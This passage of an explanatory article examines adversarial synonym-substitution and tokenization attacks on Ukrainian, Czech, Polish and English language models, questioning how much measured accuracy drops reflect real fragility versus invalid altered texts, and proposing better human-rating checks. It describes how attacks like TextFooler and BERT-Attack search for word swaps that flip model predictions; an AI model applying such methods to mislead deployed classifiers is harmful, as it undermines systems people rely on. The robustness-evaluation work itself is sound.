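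Both teams published their code, and Mudryi and Ignatenko needed only about 43 hours of graphics-card time for all their training and attacks. Attacking a commercial chat model directly would cost more. At more than 330 queries per text, TextFooler would need on the order of 100,000 calls for the Telegram posts alone. It also needs the model's confidence in each label, which a chat service may not provide. The picture test would be easier to repeat because its altered captions don't depend on the model being tested, so they could be reused unchanged on a newer one.

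## How much of the measured drop is real

An accuracy drop shows that a model is fragile only if the altered texts keep their meaning and are still grammatical. One Telegram post in the Ukrainian test said that the enemy "does not give up its attempts" (не полишає спроб) to destroy the power grid. BERT-Attack changed the verb, so that the enemy "makes no attempts" (не робить спроб). The model then stopped classifying the post as manipulative, which counted as a successful attack even though the new post means the opposite of the old one.

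Researchers can estimate how common invalid alterations are by having people read a sample. The validity rate is the share of alterations that reviewers judge grammatical and unchanged in meaning. Both Ukrainian teams checked a sample by hand, and most of the alterations reviewed in the first study failed.

### What the reviewers found

Mudryi and Ignatenko reviewed 100 examples for each combination of collection and attack, and put each example in one of three categories.

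| Attack | Texts | Good (%) | Wrong meaning (%) | Ungrammatical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | Reviews | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| One word | Headlines | 28 | 64 | 8 |
| One word | Posts | 23 | 68 | 9 |
| TextFooler | Reviews | 51 | 40 | 9 |
| TextFooler | Headlines | 38 | 56 | 6 |
| TextFooler | Posts | 38 | 57 | 5 |
| BERT-Attack | Reviews | 40 | 54 | 6 |
| BERT-Attack | Headlines | 36 | 61 | 3 |
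| BERT-Attack | Posts | 42 | 58 | 0 |

The paper concludes that BERT-Attack had the highest overall quality. BERT-Attack made the fewest grammatical errors, but TextFooler produced more good replacements on reviews and headlines. With 100 examples per row, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the sample is too small to rank the two attacks.

The one-word test did worst, with 30% good on average compared with 42% for TextFooler. It keeps the most damaging synonym, and Mudryi and Ignatenko describe no sentence-similarity filter for it. A word that turns praise into criticism will usually lower the model's confidence more than a true synonym, so the test tends to pick bad replacements. TextFooler and BERT-Attack share this bias because they also search for replacements that change the model's answer.

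About nine in ten failures were errors of meaning. If inflection were the main obstacle, far more examples would probably have been ungrammatical. The table may understate inflection's role somewhat, because an example with both faults could appear only once, and because inflection can itself cause an error of meaning, as when the software confused "morning" with "small wound". But many of the published failures have nothing to do with endings. In a review of a baby lotion, for example, TextFooler replaced a verb with a correctly inflected one that has a different meaning, changing Не викликає алергії ("Doesn't cause allergies") to Не веселить алергії ("Doesn't cheer up allergies").

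### Correcting the drop on reviews

TextFooler lowered Ukr-RoBERTa's accuracy on reviews by 40.27 points, and 51% of the sampled alterations were good. Mudryi and Ignatenko don't combine the two figures. The estimates below are therefore not from their study, and they assume that the sample is typical of the reviews on which the attack succeeded. If 51% of whole reviews were valid, the drop on valid texts is

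$$40.27 \times 0.51 \approx 20.5 \text{ points}$$

If the 51% refers to single replacements, much less remains. The attack changed 15.8% of the words, or about four per review. A review is wholly valid only if all four replacements are. If errors are independent, this gives

$$0.51^4 \approx 0.07, \qquad 40.27 \times 0.07 \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

The study's wording mostly supports the lower estimate. Mudryi and Ignatenko say they reviewed "examples", but they accepted a replacement when it kept the original word's form and meaning, and their tables give percentages of replacements. The other figures also support the lower estimate. If each review had four independent replacements, about 85% of single replacements would have to be good for 51% of whole reviews to be valid. Only 40% were good in the one-word test, which used the same dictionary. For the Telegram posts, in which TextFooler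 changed about ten words each, 90% would have to be good, but only 23% were in the one-word test. TextFooler's similarity filter is unlikely to make that much difference. The wording isn't conclusive, though, because the study also prints whole texts with several changed words under the heading "Good replacements".

A 20-point drop would be a serious weakness, but the lower estimate of 2.8 points corresponds to about 40 of the roughly 1,500 reviews in the test set, too few to say much about which model is more robust.

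The lower estimate is probably too low, because it treats every review as if it had exactly four changes. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, made a similar correction for English and allowed for the varying number of changes:

$$P(\text{valid text}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, v^i$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that changed $i$ words, and $v$ is the validity rate of a single replacement. Suppose half the reviews had one changed word and half had seven. The average would still be four, but 26% of the reviews would be wholly valid instead of 7%. Mudryi and Ignatenko don't publish the distribution, so nobody can apply this formula to their results.

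Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Hauser and colleagues expect their formula to be optimistic, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes even when each change is acceptable alone. But if bad replacements cluster in the same few reviews, more reviews are intact than if the errors were independent.

The estimate for BERT-Attack on reviews is probably the most dependable of these. The attack changed only about one word per review, so it hardly matters whether validity is judged by whole texts or single replacements. The measured drop for the same model was 12.97 points, and with 40% valid, about 5 points of it are real. The one-word test gives almost the same result, if its drop of 12.63 is in percentage points.

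Even so, a careful attack might cause a larger drop than the corrected one. The correction discards every success that used a bad replacement, but the search stopped as soon as the answer changed. A search limited to valid replacements might still have changed the answer on some of those reviews.

### When the correct answer changes too

A good synonym can also change which answer is correct. Replacing хороший ("good") with непоганий ("not bad"), for instance, may lower the correct star rating. One of BERT-Attack's most frequent successful swaps weakens the praise even more, replacing чудово ("wonderfully") with нормально ("fine").

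The same thing happens in an example that Mudryi and Ignatenko list as good. A one-star review said that a filter абсолютно не працює ("absolutely doesn't work"). The attack changed this to практично не працює ("practically doesn't work"), and the model raised the rating to two stars, as many readers probably would.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an English example of a synonym swap that changes the correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. Detecting manipulation also often depends on word choice. In one Ukrainian post praising the army's artillery, the attack replaced the colloquial файно with the neutral добре. Both words mean "well" here, and the model stopped classifying the post as manipulative.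 If the label depends on tone, the changed prediction isn't clearly an error.

The correction above would also discard some apparent mistakes. In a review of cooking oil, for example, BERT-Attack changed "the oil is good" to "the water is good", and the predicted rating fell from five stars to four. The meaning changed, but the review is just as positive, so the lower rating still looks like a mistake.

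English results suggest that it matters a great deal whether altered texts keep their meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people judge short English reviews, some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the original label, positive or negative, to 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But when they saw the two versions together, they rated how well TextFooler had preserved the meaning at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. BERT-Attack scored lower on both measures, at 71.1% and 2.07.

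Most of TextFooler's English successes stand if the altered text only has to keep its label. If every replacement has to keep its meaning, Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of them are valid. For a classification test, the label seems the more relevant standard, because it determines whether the model's new answer is wrong. The 85.9% figure can't be applied to the Ukrainian reviews, though, because with five possible ratings, a much smaller change in tone is enough to change the correct one.

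### Better synonyms and smaller drops

The picture-search study allows a more direct check because it replaced words in the same captions with synonyms from three different sources. Mudryi and Laba reviewed 500 replacements from each source. The last column shows how far HIT@1, the share of captions for which the right picture ranked first, fell from 32.1% on unaltered captions.

| Method | Correct (%) | Ungrammatical (%) | Wrong meaning (%) | Drop in HIT@1 (points) |
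|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 35.2 | 27.6 | 37.2 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 21.2 |
| Hybrid | 90.4 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 15.3 |

The drop shrinks as the validity rate rises, but not in proportion. GPT-4o's synonyms were correct more than twice as often as the dictionary's, yet the drop was only 3.3 points smaller. The hybrid method improved the validity rate by 5.8 points over GPT-4o, and the drop shrank by another 5.9. The hybrid's synonyms must have been easier for the model in some way that these ratings don't measure.

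The figures also put a limit on how much of each drop bad replacements could have caused. Suppose every invalid replacement made the model lose a picture it would otherwise have found. The loss from invalid replacements would be

$$(1 - v) \times 32.1$$

where $v$ is the validity rate. For the hybrid method this is 3.1 points, so at least 12.2 of the 15.3 points come from replacements that the reviewers accepted. For GPT-4o the limit is 4.9 points, which leaves 16.3. For the dictionary it is 20.8 of 24.5 points, so the dictionary result says little about the model. This calculation assumes that the reviewed replacements are typical and that every altered caption counts equally.

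GPT-4o's remaining drop of 16.3 points is larger than the entire English drop of 11.2 points. If the ratings are right, bad synonyms can't explain the whole gap between Ukrainian and English. This is better evidence of real fragility than anything in the first study.

Any estimate of how much of the drop is real depends heavily on what the reviewers accepted as correct. Mudryi and Laba present the hybrid's "straw hat" and "puppy" as examples of its quality, so they may have counted such narrower words as correct even where they made the caption false. The same correction can't be made for English and Czech because there are no ratings for their synonyms.

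### English attacks have the same problem

Jin and colleagues had reported that their own reviewers found most of TextFooler's altered sentences similar to the originals. With similar sentences scored as 1, ambiguous ones as 0.5 and dissimilar ones as 0, the average was 0.91 on film reviews and 0.86 on SNLI.

Morris and colleagues suspected the question was too lenient, because two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if one changed word alters the meaning. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below the 4 they required. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise reports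 that most attacks fool the model but often produce unnatural language and change the correct label.

Hauser and colleagues showed people single replacements with some of the surrounding text. On average, raters at least somewhat agreed that the meaning was the same for 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 7% of BERT-Attack's. The higher Ukrainian figures don't mean the Ukrainian synonyms were better, because Hauser and colleagues averaged the answers of five paid raters on a seven-point scale, while Mudryi and Ignatenko sorted their own system's output into three categories.

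*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) looked for the causes in 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an English attack that takes its synonyms directly from WordNet. Only 20.2% matched the sense the word had in the sentence, and 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. For instance, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but it fits only when someone is pushing for a course of action, not in "I highly recommend it". The Ukrainian dictionary produced a very similar error when it replaced "recommend" with a verb that usually means to introduce a person. Chiang and Lee identified the senses with software instead of human raters, so their percentages are approximate.

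They also found that the filters catch few of these errors. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave a sentence about the same score whether a word was replaced with its antonym or a synonym. When they deliberately broke an average of 4.37 verb forms per text, the grammar checker LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors.

Stricter filters can remove many of the bad examples, but they also make the attack far less successful. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and checked grammar with LanguageTool. Raters then agreed, on average, that the altered film reviews kept their meaning. TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp.

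Hauser and colleagues object that such strict thresholds also discard many acceptable replacements. They made a smaller change, keeping the threshold the same but comparing each new version of a text with the original instead of the previous version. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. English models therefore have a real weakness, but its measured size depends heavily on how strictly the tester defines a synonym.

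### Which part is specific to Ukrainian

Most of the invalid replacements in the Ukrainian text study come from problems that English shares. English has WordNet and counter-fitted vectors, yet attacks on English text still confuse word senses and let bad replacements through their filters. Building the same resources for Ukrainian would help, but attacks would still need a further check on meaning to produce valid texts.

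The main added difficulty in Ukrainian is making a replacement word fit the sentence grammatically, and how often this fails depends on the words and the tool. TextFooler's replacements, which included many adjectives and verbs, were ungrammatical in 5% to 9% of cases. In the picture captions, where only nouns were replaced, 27.6% of the dictionary's replacements were ungrammatical, compared with 1.2% of the hybrid method's. Seven in eight of the hybrid method's errors were errors of meaning.

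Attacks on English texts often introduce grammatical errors. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues reported new ones in 50.5% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 55.4% of those altered by BERT-Attack. These figures aren't comparable with the Ukrainian ones because the participants judged whole texts and answered a separate question about grammar. But they suggest that the Ukrainian reviewers might have reported more grammatical errors if they had judged grammar separately from meaning.

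### What a sound check requires

Neither Ukrainian study reports how many people rated the replacements or how often they agreed. One person's judgment is a weak basis for a validity rate. Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings per text on a five-point scale, and on average only about five raters chose the same answer. A sound check needs several raters who did not work on the attack. They should be native speakers, because in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, native speakers were stricter than people with limited English when judging whether the meaning had been preserved.

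The raters' agreement should be reported in a form that allows for chance. A common measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each rater rejects 60% of the texts, they will agree on 52% by chance. Actual agreement on 80% would then give a kappa of 0.58, which is only moderate.

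The raters should judge whole texts, with the changed words highlighted so they don't miss them. They should decide separately whether each text is grammatical, whether it means the same as the original, and what its correct label is. When choosing labels, they should also see some unaltered texts, because people sometimes disagree with the official labels of those too, as the English participants did for about 11% of the unaltered reviews.

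The study can then report the drop on valid texts only:

$$D_{valid} = \frac{\text{correct answers overturned by a valid text}}{\text{all test texts}} \times 100$$

A text counts as valid here if the raters find that it is grammatical and keeps the original text's meaning and correct label. Reporting the drop without the meaning requirement would also be useful, since the "good water" review shows that a model can make a real mistake on a text whose meaning has changed.

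A tester needs about 385 texts for each attack and collection to estimate a validity rate near 50% to within 5 points. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents per rating. At that rate, ten ratings of each text would cost about $230, though Ukrainian raters may charge more and long Telegram posts take longer to read.

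## Whether inflection itself makes models more fragile

Inflection makes synonym tests harder to build, but it doesn't necessarily make models easier to mislead. OpenCLIP's larger drop in Ukrainian than in English may not be due to inflection, because the two languages also differ in training data.

Weak tools can also make a model look robust. In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024), which covers five languages, every attack had difficulty with Arabic. The paper gives Arabic's inflection as a plausible reason. But the models that generated the replacements were also trained on less Arabic than text in the other languages, so the Arabic classifiers may have held up only because the attacks were weak.

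### How inflection could mislead a model

A model learns a word from the sentences that contain it, and inflection divides those sentences among many forms. Suppose a collection of English text contains "new" 1,400 times and its Ukrainian translation contains the fourteen forms of новий 1,400 times in total. If the forms were equally common, the model would see each one 100 times. In practice, a few forms would make up most of the total, and the rarest might appear only a few times.

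Subword tokens should reduce the problem of each form being rare. If the tokenizer splits новою into нов and ою, the model can reuse what it learned about нов from other forms. But tokenizers choose their pieces by frequency, and the splits often ignore the boundary between stem and ending. The survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. Arbitrary splits hide the parts that related forms share, and longer token sequences mean that a fixed number of training tokens covers less content.

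Splitting a word into pieces can weaken the link a model makes between that word and an image. In Mudryi and Laba's caption about a man fixing a bicycle, OpenCLIP linked велосипед, the more common Ukrainian word for "bicycle", to the bicycle in the picture. The link was weaker when the caption used the rarer synonym ровер, which was split into ро and вер, and вер contributed little or nothing to the match.

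The example doesn't involve inflection, though. Велосипед and ровер are both masculine and take the same endings. They differ in frequency and in how the tokenizer splits them, so an English model could have the same trouble with a rare English word. Inflection would be the cause if the model recognised ровер but not its instrumental form ровером, but Mudryi and Laba don't report such a comparison.

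### Four attacks in three languages

Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, compared English with Polish and Czech, two relatives of Ukrainian with similar inflection. They fine-tuned a model pretrained for each language (BERT for English, HerBERT for Polish and RobeCzech for Czech) to classify texts by topic and by sentiment, then ran four attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, much as the original English versions do. TextBugger mostly makes small spelling changes, such as swapping two letters or inserting a space. WordNetTextFooler draws synonyms from a WordNet and allows for inflection.

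All four attacks ranked words the same way and had to keep the altered text's cosine similarity to the original at 0.9 or above. The last four columns give the accuracy drop in points.

| Task and language | Labels | Words per text | Accuracy before (%) | TextBugger | TextFooler | WordNetTextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, English | 4 | 38 | 94.72 | 1.90 | 8.44 | 2.78 | 2.36 |
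| Topic, Polish | 34 | 186 | 94.88 | 5.10 | 8.54 | 5.10 | 2.03 |
| Topic, Czech | 37 | 247 | 83.33 | 5.38 | 10.84 | 0.86 | 4.23 |
| Sentiment, English | 2 | 211 | 95.17 | 10.33 | 19.69 | 9.38 | 4.46 |
| Sentiment, Polish | 2 | 129 | 98.25 | 7.66 | 9.72 | 4.13 | 2.81 |
| Sentiment, Czech | 3 | 50 | 86.59 | 7.99 | 22.62 | 1.84 | 3.04 |

If inflection made models fragile, English should lose the least in both tasks. On topics, it lost less than Polish or Czech in six of eight comparisons, though by only 0.1 points against Polish under TextFooler. On sentiment, it lost less in only one of eight, dropping 19.69 under TextFooler while Czech dropped 22.62. Walkowiak and colleagues conclude that the English model is more robust on topics and the Polish and Czech models on sentiment.

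The paper also calls TextBugger the most damaging attack, but its table shows a larger drop for TextFooler in every row. Perhaps the two column headings are swapped. On Polish topics, the altered texts from TextFooler and WordNetTextFooler have almost identical similarity scores, so one would expect similar drops. The table gives 8.54 for TextFooler and 5.10 for WordNetTextFooler, but if the headings were corrected, both would be 5.10. The count of comparisons above would stay the same, but the large Czech drop would be due to spelling changes.

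### Why the languages are hard to compare

Differences in text length between the languages' datasets could explain the reversal even if inflection has no effect. English has the shortest texts in the task where it lost the least and the longest in the task where it lost the most. The similarity threshold lets an attack change more words in a longer text. If an encoder simply averaged the word vectors, a threshold of 0.9 would let an attack replace a tenth of the words with unrelated ones. That would be 3 words in an English news text and 24 in a Czech one, but 21 in an English film review and 5 in a Czech one.

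English also has an advantage in topic classification because its model has only four labels. A model with 34 or 37 labels has many more similar categories that it can wrongly choose. The English topic model was also trained on 120,000 texts, compared with 6,885 for Polish and 11,955 for Czech. Each language also has its own pretrained model, so a difference in robustness may come from how its developers trained it.

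The attacks may not have been equally strong. WordNetTextFooler barely affected the Czech news classifier, but the altered texts kept 99.56% of the original wording, which is about one changed word in a text of 247 words. There may have been few Czech synonyms available to the attack, and Walkowiak and colleagues name only the Polish WordNet as a source.

A closer comparison was possible, because the Polish sentiment texts come from MultiEmo, a collection of reviews that exists in several languages, including English. Attacking the Polish and English versions of the same reviews would have removed the differences in topic and labels and most of the difference in length. Walkowiak and colleagues used both versions only in a later part of their study.

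### Scoring similarity in three ways

Walkowiak and colleagues compared three automatic measures and didn't ask people to judge the altered texts. ROUGE measures how much wording two texts share. Natural language inference (NLI) uses a model to estimate the probability that one text follows from the other. Semantic similarity is the cosine between the texts' vectors. The table shows their results averaged over the six collections, with each collection weighted equally.

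| Attack | ROUGE (%) | NLI (%) | Semantic similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 93.2 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| TextFooler | 95.0 | 77.9 | 98.1 |
| WordNetTextFooler | 96.6 | 83.9 | 98.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 95.4 | 86.0 | 98.1 |

TextBugger scores lowest on ROUGE, presumably because ROUGE counts a misspelled word as a different word even when a reader would recognise it. TextBugger scores highest on NLI and TextFooler lowest. All four have nearly the same semantic similarity scores.

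Walkowiak and colleagues count steady semantic similarity scores as an advantage and describe NLI as unstable because its scores vary widely and fall close to zero for some texts. But they measured semantic similarity with the same encoder they had used to remove every text scoring below 0.9, so the remaining scores were guaranteed to be high and even. The low NLI scores may be more useful if they mark texts whose meaning changed. Only human ratings could settle which measure is right.

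TextFooler doesn't seem to have preserved meaning much worse in the inflected languages. Its average NLI score is 78% in English, 80% in Polish and 75% in Czech. However, these scores reveal little about grammar, and Walkowiak and colleagues don't describe any step that inflects TextFooler's replacements.

### Searching for inflection inside a model

In the second half of the study, Walkowiak and colleagues looked for circuits that process inflection. A circuit here is a small set of connections inside a model that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task.

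1. They trained XLM-RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of Polish and English MultiEmo reviews, which it did with 94% accuracy.
2. They prepared pairs of sentences that differ in one noun. In one Polish set, the new noun has the same form in several cases, like *disco*. In the other, it has regular endings, like *impreza* ("party"). A third set is in English.
3. They ran the model on both sentences of each pair. For every connection, they estimated how far confidence in the correct label would shift if that connection carried the signal from the altered sentence.
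4. They kept the 50 connections with the largest effect as a circuit, then made larger circuits with up to 300.
5. They tested each circuit by running the original sentence through it while every other connection carried the signal from the altered one.

Connections that matter for nouns with regular endings, but not for nouns whose form never changes, may process inflection. The comparison identified five attention heads in the model's first layer, which are components that pass information between words.

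Walkowiak and colleagues then tested the circuits on reviews altered by the four attacks. The circuits found with regular endings had the highest average accuracy under every attack. Across all attacks and sizes, they averaged 57.1%, compared with 51.4% for the circuits found with unchanging nouns and 53.8% for the English ones. The researchers conclude that components for inflection make a model more robust, contrary to the claim that inflection makes it fragile.

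The evidence for this is weak because most of the circuits couldn't do the task even on unaltered sentences, so they had no ability for an attack to reduce. Those with 75 or more connections scored between 44% and 60% on unaltered sentences, and guessing between positive and negative gives about 50%. Each set has 244 examples, so chance alone can move a score by about 6 points either way, and twelve of these fifteen scores are within that margin of 50%.

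That leaves the circuits with 50 connections.

| Circuit found with | Accuracy on unaltered sentences (%) | Average accuracy on attacked reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular endings (Polish) | 89.1 | 80.7 |
| Unchanging nouns (Polish) | 70.2 | 60.1 |
| English nouns | 85.5 | 75.4 |

On attacked reviews, the circuit for regular endings scores 20.6 points higher than the one for unchanging nouns, but it already scored 19 points higher on unaltered sentences. It seems to be better in general, with little sign that it is especially robust to attacks.

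The 244 examples may also include as few as 25 different texts, because each text appeared ten times with different nouns. The researchers kept only pairs in which the new noun changed the model's prediction, so these pairs are unusual by design. Polish nouns that never change form are often loanwords, so the five attention heads may respond to something other than endings.

### Czech as a second inflected language

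Czech has seven cases and three genders, like Ukrainian. If inflection were the main reason for OpenCLIP's losses in Ukrainian, its losses in Czech should be about as large. Mudryi and Laba repeated their picture-search experiment in Czech with the same pictures and model and a translated version of the GPT-4o prompt. The last two columns show HIT@1 after further training on ordinary Czech captions alone, and on ordinary and altered captions together.

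| Czech captions | HIT@1 | HIT@5 | MRR | HIT@1 after ordinary training | HIT@1 with altered captions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 32.76 | 54.68 | 43.19 | 40.67 | 40.88 |
| Dictionary synonyms | 14.73 | 32.70 | 23.83 | 19.07 | 20.07 |
| GPT-4o synonyms | 15.53 | 48.63 | 30.83 | 29.23 | 29.37 |
| Hybrid | 21.33 | 52.10 | 35.49 | 33.27 | 33.67 |

OpenCLIP started at almost the same HIT@1 in Czech and Ukrainian, so comparing these two languages avoids the unequal starting points that complicate the comparison with English. With GPT-4o's synonyms, it lost 53% of its HIT@1 score in Czech and 66% in Ukrainian. With the hybrid method, it lost 35% in Czech and 48% in Ukrainian. Only HIT@5 with dictionary synonyms fell more in Czech, by 22 points compared with 15 in Ukrainian. The two dictionaries came from different sources, and different software inflected the words.

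Mudryi and Laba offer two explanations for the smaller Czech drops but test neither. One is that Czech captions are shorter and leave fewer opportunities for a mismatch. This is doubtful, because each altered caption has one noun replaced, and one noun makes up more of a short caption than of a long one. The other is that XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary covers Czech better, so its tokenizer splits fewer Czech words into harmful pieces. This is more plausible and easy to check by counting the tokens in each synonym.

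Training on ordinary Czech captions raised HIT@1 on unaltered captions to 40.67, close to the 41.6 that OpenCLIP reaches in English without extra training. After this training, GPT-4o's synonyms reduced the model's first hits in Czech by 28%, almost the same as the 27% in English. The added captions removed much of the original loss even though Czech was as inflected as before, so inflection can't by itself explain that loss.

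The match with English may be partly coincidental. The training and test captions came from the same collection, English received no such training, and nobody rated the synonyms in either language. Ukrainian has similar inflection and received the same training, but still lost 41%. Ukrainian probably trails Czech because the two differ in something else, such as token coverage or the quality of the captions and synonyms.

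Training on altered captions added only 0.14 points in Czech for GPT-4o's synonyms and 1.0 for the dictionary's. Mudryi and Laba write that the dictionary captions had the largest relative gain, but in their table HIT@1 rose by 36% for those captions and by 89% for GPT-4o's.

### Changing only the token boundaries

Replacing a word with a synonym changes the word, its frequency and its tokens at once. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, changed only the tokens. If a tokenizer normally splits машиною into машин and ою, for example, their program might give the model ма, шин and ою. The letters stay the same, so this can't change the meaning or break the grammar.

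They tested 27 languages, including Ukrainian, on six tasks with three fairly small models. Random splits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score the most, by an average of 23.8% compared with normal tokens, while Qwen3-8B's fell by 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B's by 9.9%. Splitting everything into single characters lowered the three models' scores by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Larger models seem somewhat less affected. On one question-answering task, random splits lowered the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by 14.6%, and that of one with 14 billion by 10.8%.

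Random splits usually make a text longer in tokens, which could itself hurt performance. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this by repeating a multiple-choice science test using only splits that left the length nearly unchanged. The table covers a selection of languages, with texts 0% to 5% longer than normal.

| Language | Inflection | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | With other tokens of similar length (%) | Drop in points |
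|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | little | 88.00 | 87.90 | 0.10 |
| Russian | rich | 82.90 | 81.10 | 1.80 |
| Vietnamese | none | 81.80 | 79.42 | 2.38 |
| Ukrainian | rich | 78.60 | 75.80 | 2.80 |
| Danish | little | 81.00 | 78.18 | 2.82 |
| Dutch | little | 79.90 | 76.80 | 3.10 |
| Slovak | rich | 78.20 | 75.10 | 3.10 |
| Hungarian | rich | 78.90 | 71.10 | 7.80 |

Accuracy fell by about one question in a thousand in English and 28 in a thousand in Ukrainian. Inflection doesn't seem to explain this gap, because accuracy in Danish and Dutch, which inflect little, fell about as much as in Ukrainian, and it fell more in Vietnamese than in Russian. English is the outlier, perhaps because models see much more of it in training.

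Ukrainian accuracy was lower still, at 70.87%, for splits slightly shorter than normal. Such splits are rare, so this score is probably based on few questions. Serbian accuracy rose for these splits, from 77.60% to 81.25%, which also suggests a good deal of noise.

Ghosh and Jyothi report that models are more sensitive to changed splits in languages whose words normally take more tokens. They acknowledge that their study doesn't isolate the cause, which could be a language's share of the vocabulary or the amount of its text in training. The experiment is also somewhat artificial, since a model in ordinary use always receives the tokenizer's normal split. It shows that unfamiliar tokens can cause errors even when every word stays the same. For ровер, however, ро and вер are the normal tokens, and the model more likely has trouble because they rarely appeared together in its training text.

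### Inflection or too little data

Researchers have argued longer about a related question, whether inflected languages are harder for models to learn at all. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string together endings with one meaning each, with fusional languages, in which one ending can carry several meanings. Models predicted text less well in agglutinative languages, even when trained on the same number of tokens.

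The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Arnett and Bergen adjusted the amount of training text for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each in the usual encoding and basic Latin letters one, so a gigabyte of Ukrainian contains much less text than a gigabyte of English. Arnett and Bergen attribute the differences to the amount of data.

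*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) disputes that conclusion. The tokenizers, vocabulary sizes and languages changed between the experiments along with the correction, so any of these could have narrowed the gap. The p-value of 0.077 also doesn't show that the difference is gone. It means that if no real difference existed, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the remaining one in about one of 13 repeats.

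English and the Slavic languages are both classed as fusional, so a difference between fusional languages and another group would not explain a gap between English and Ukrainian. Poelman and colleagues propose a finer measure, the average number of different tokens that can follow a given token inside a word. It is 2.12 for English, 4.58 for Czech, 4.74 for Polish and 7.14 for Finnish. More possible continuations should make the next token harder to predict, but Poelman and colleagues haven't shown that this leads to worse models.

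Other results are also mixed. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026) compared programs that analyse sentence grammar and found that morphological complexity still helped to explain differences in performance after controlling for the amount of training data. Shani and colleagues conclude from their survey that the effect of rich inflection depends on the tokenizer and the training data, and largely disappears under some conditions. None of these studies measured robustness, and a model could predict Ukrainian text less well than English yet be no easier to mislead with a synonym in Ukrainian.

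### An experiment that could separate them

To test inflection alone, a researcher would have to change it while keeping the text and the amount of data the same. One way is to add it to English. A program could attach invented case and gender endings to the nouns in a large text collection, with matching endings on the adjectives. *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking* (2026) used a similar method for another purpose, inserting case markers into English sentences and training models on the altered text and on the original.

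The robustness experiment would need at least four models, trained on plain or inflected English and on a small or large amount of it. The researcher would attack all four with the same synonyms, adding the right endings for the inflected models. If $L$ is the share of correct answers that the attack overturns, then

$$I = (L_{infl,\,small} - L_{plain,\,small}) - (L_{infl,\,large} - L_{plain,\,large})$$

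measures how far the effect of inflection depends on scarce data. Suppose that inflection raised the loss from 25% to 40% with little text, but only from 20% to 22% with plenty. $I$ would be 13 points, and more text would solve most of the problem. If inflection added 15 points in both cases, $I$ would be zero and inflection would be harmful in its own right.

The models would need the same design, and their tokenizers would need the same training method and vocabulary size. The researcher should measure the amount of data in sentences, because inflection changes the number of tokens and bytes. Human readers would have to approve the synonyms, and each model would need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

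Invented endings are more regular than real ones, so it would be useful to run the opposite experiment too, comparing a model trained on ordinary Ukrainian with one trained on the same text reduced to lemmas. Cotterell and colleagues did this for text prediction in 2018, and according to Shani and colleagues, reducing words to lemmas largely removed the disadvantage of inflected languages. But it also discards information. Without case endings, free word order can leave it unclear who did what to whom.

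A simpler test could use existing models. A tester would replace велосипед with ровер in sentences that require the nominative, and велосипедом with ровером in those that require the instrumental, then do the same for many other pairs. For each form, the tester would record how common it is in a large text collection and how many tokens it takes. If rare forms cause more errors, but case makes no difference among equally common forms with the same number of tokens, then case endings cause errors only by making words rarer or splitting them into more tokens.

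## Tests that need no synonyms: typing errors, changed endings and minimal pairs

Some tests don't change a text's vocabulary, so they need no synonym dictionary. One kind adds typing errors, another changes only the endings of words, and a third checks whether a model scores a correct sentence higher than an incorrect one. These tests need, respectively, a keyboard layout, a list of word forms and a set of grammar rules, all of which exist for Ukrainian.

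### How MulTypo makes typing errors

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MulTypo, a program that adds typing errors to text in 12 languages.

1. It multiplies the number of words by a chosen rate to get the number of errors. At 10%, a text of 100 words gets ten.
2. It picks a word at random, favouring longer ones, so that it picks a 16-letter word twice as often as a four-letter one. It skips numbers, because a wrong number could change the correct answer.
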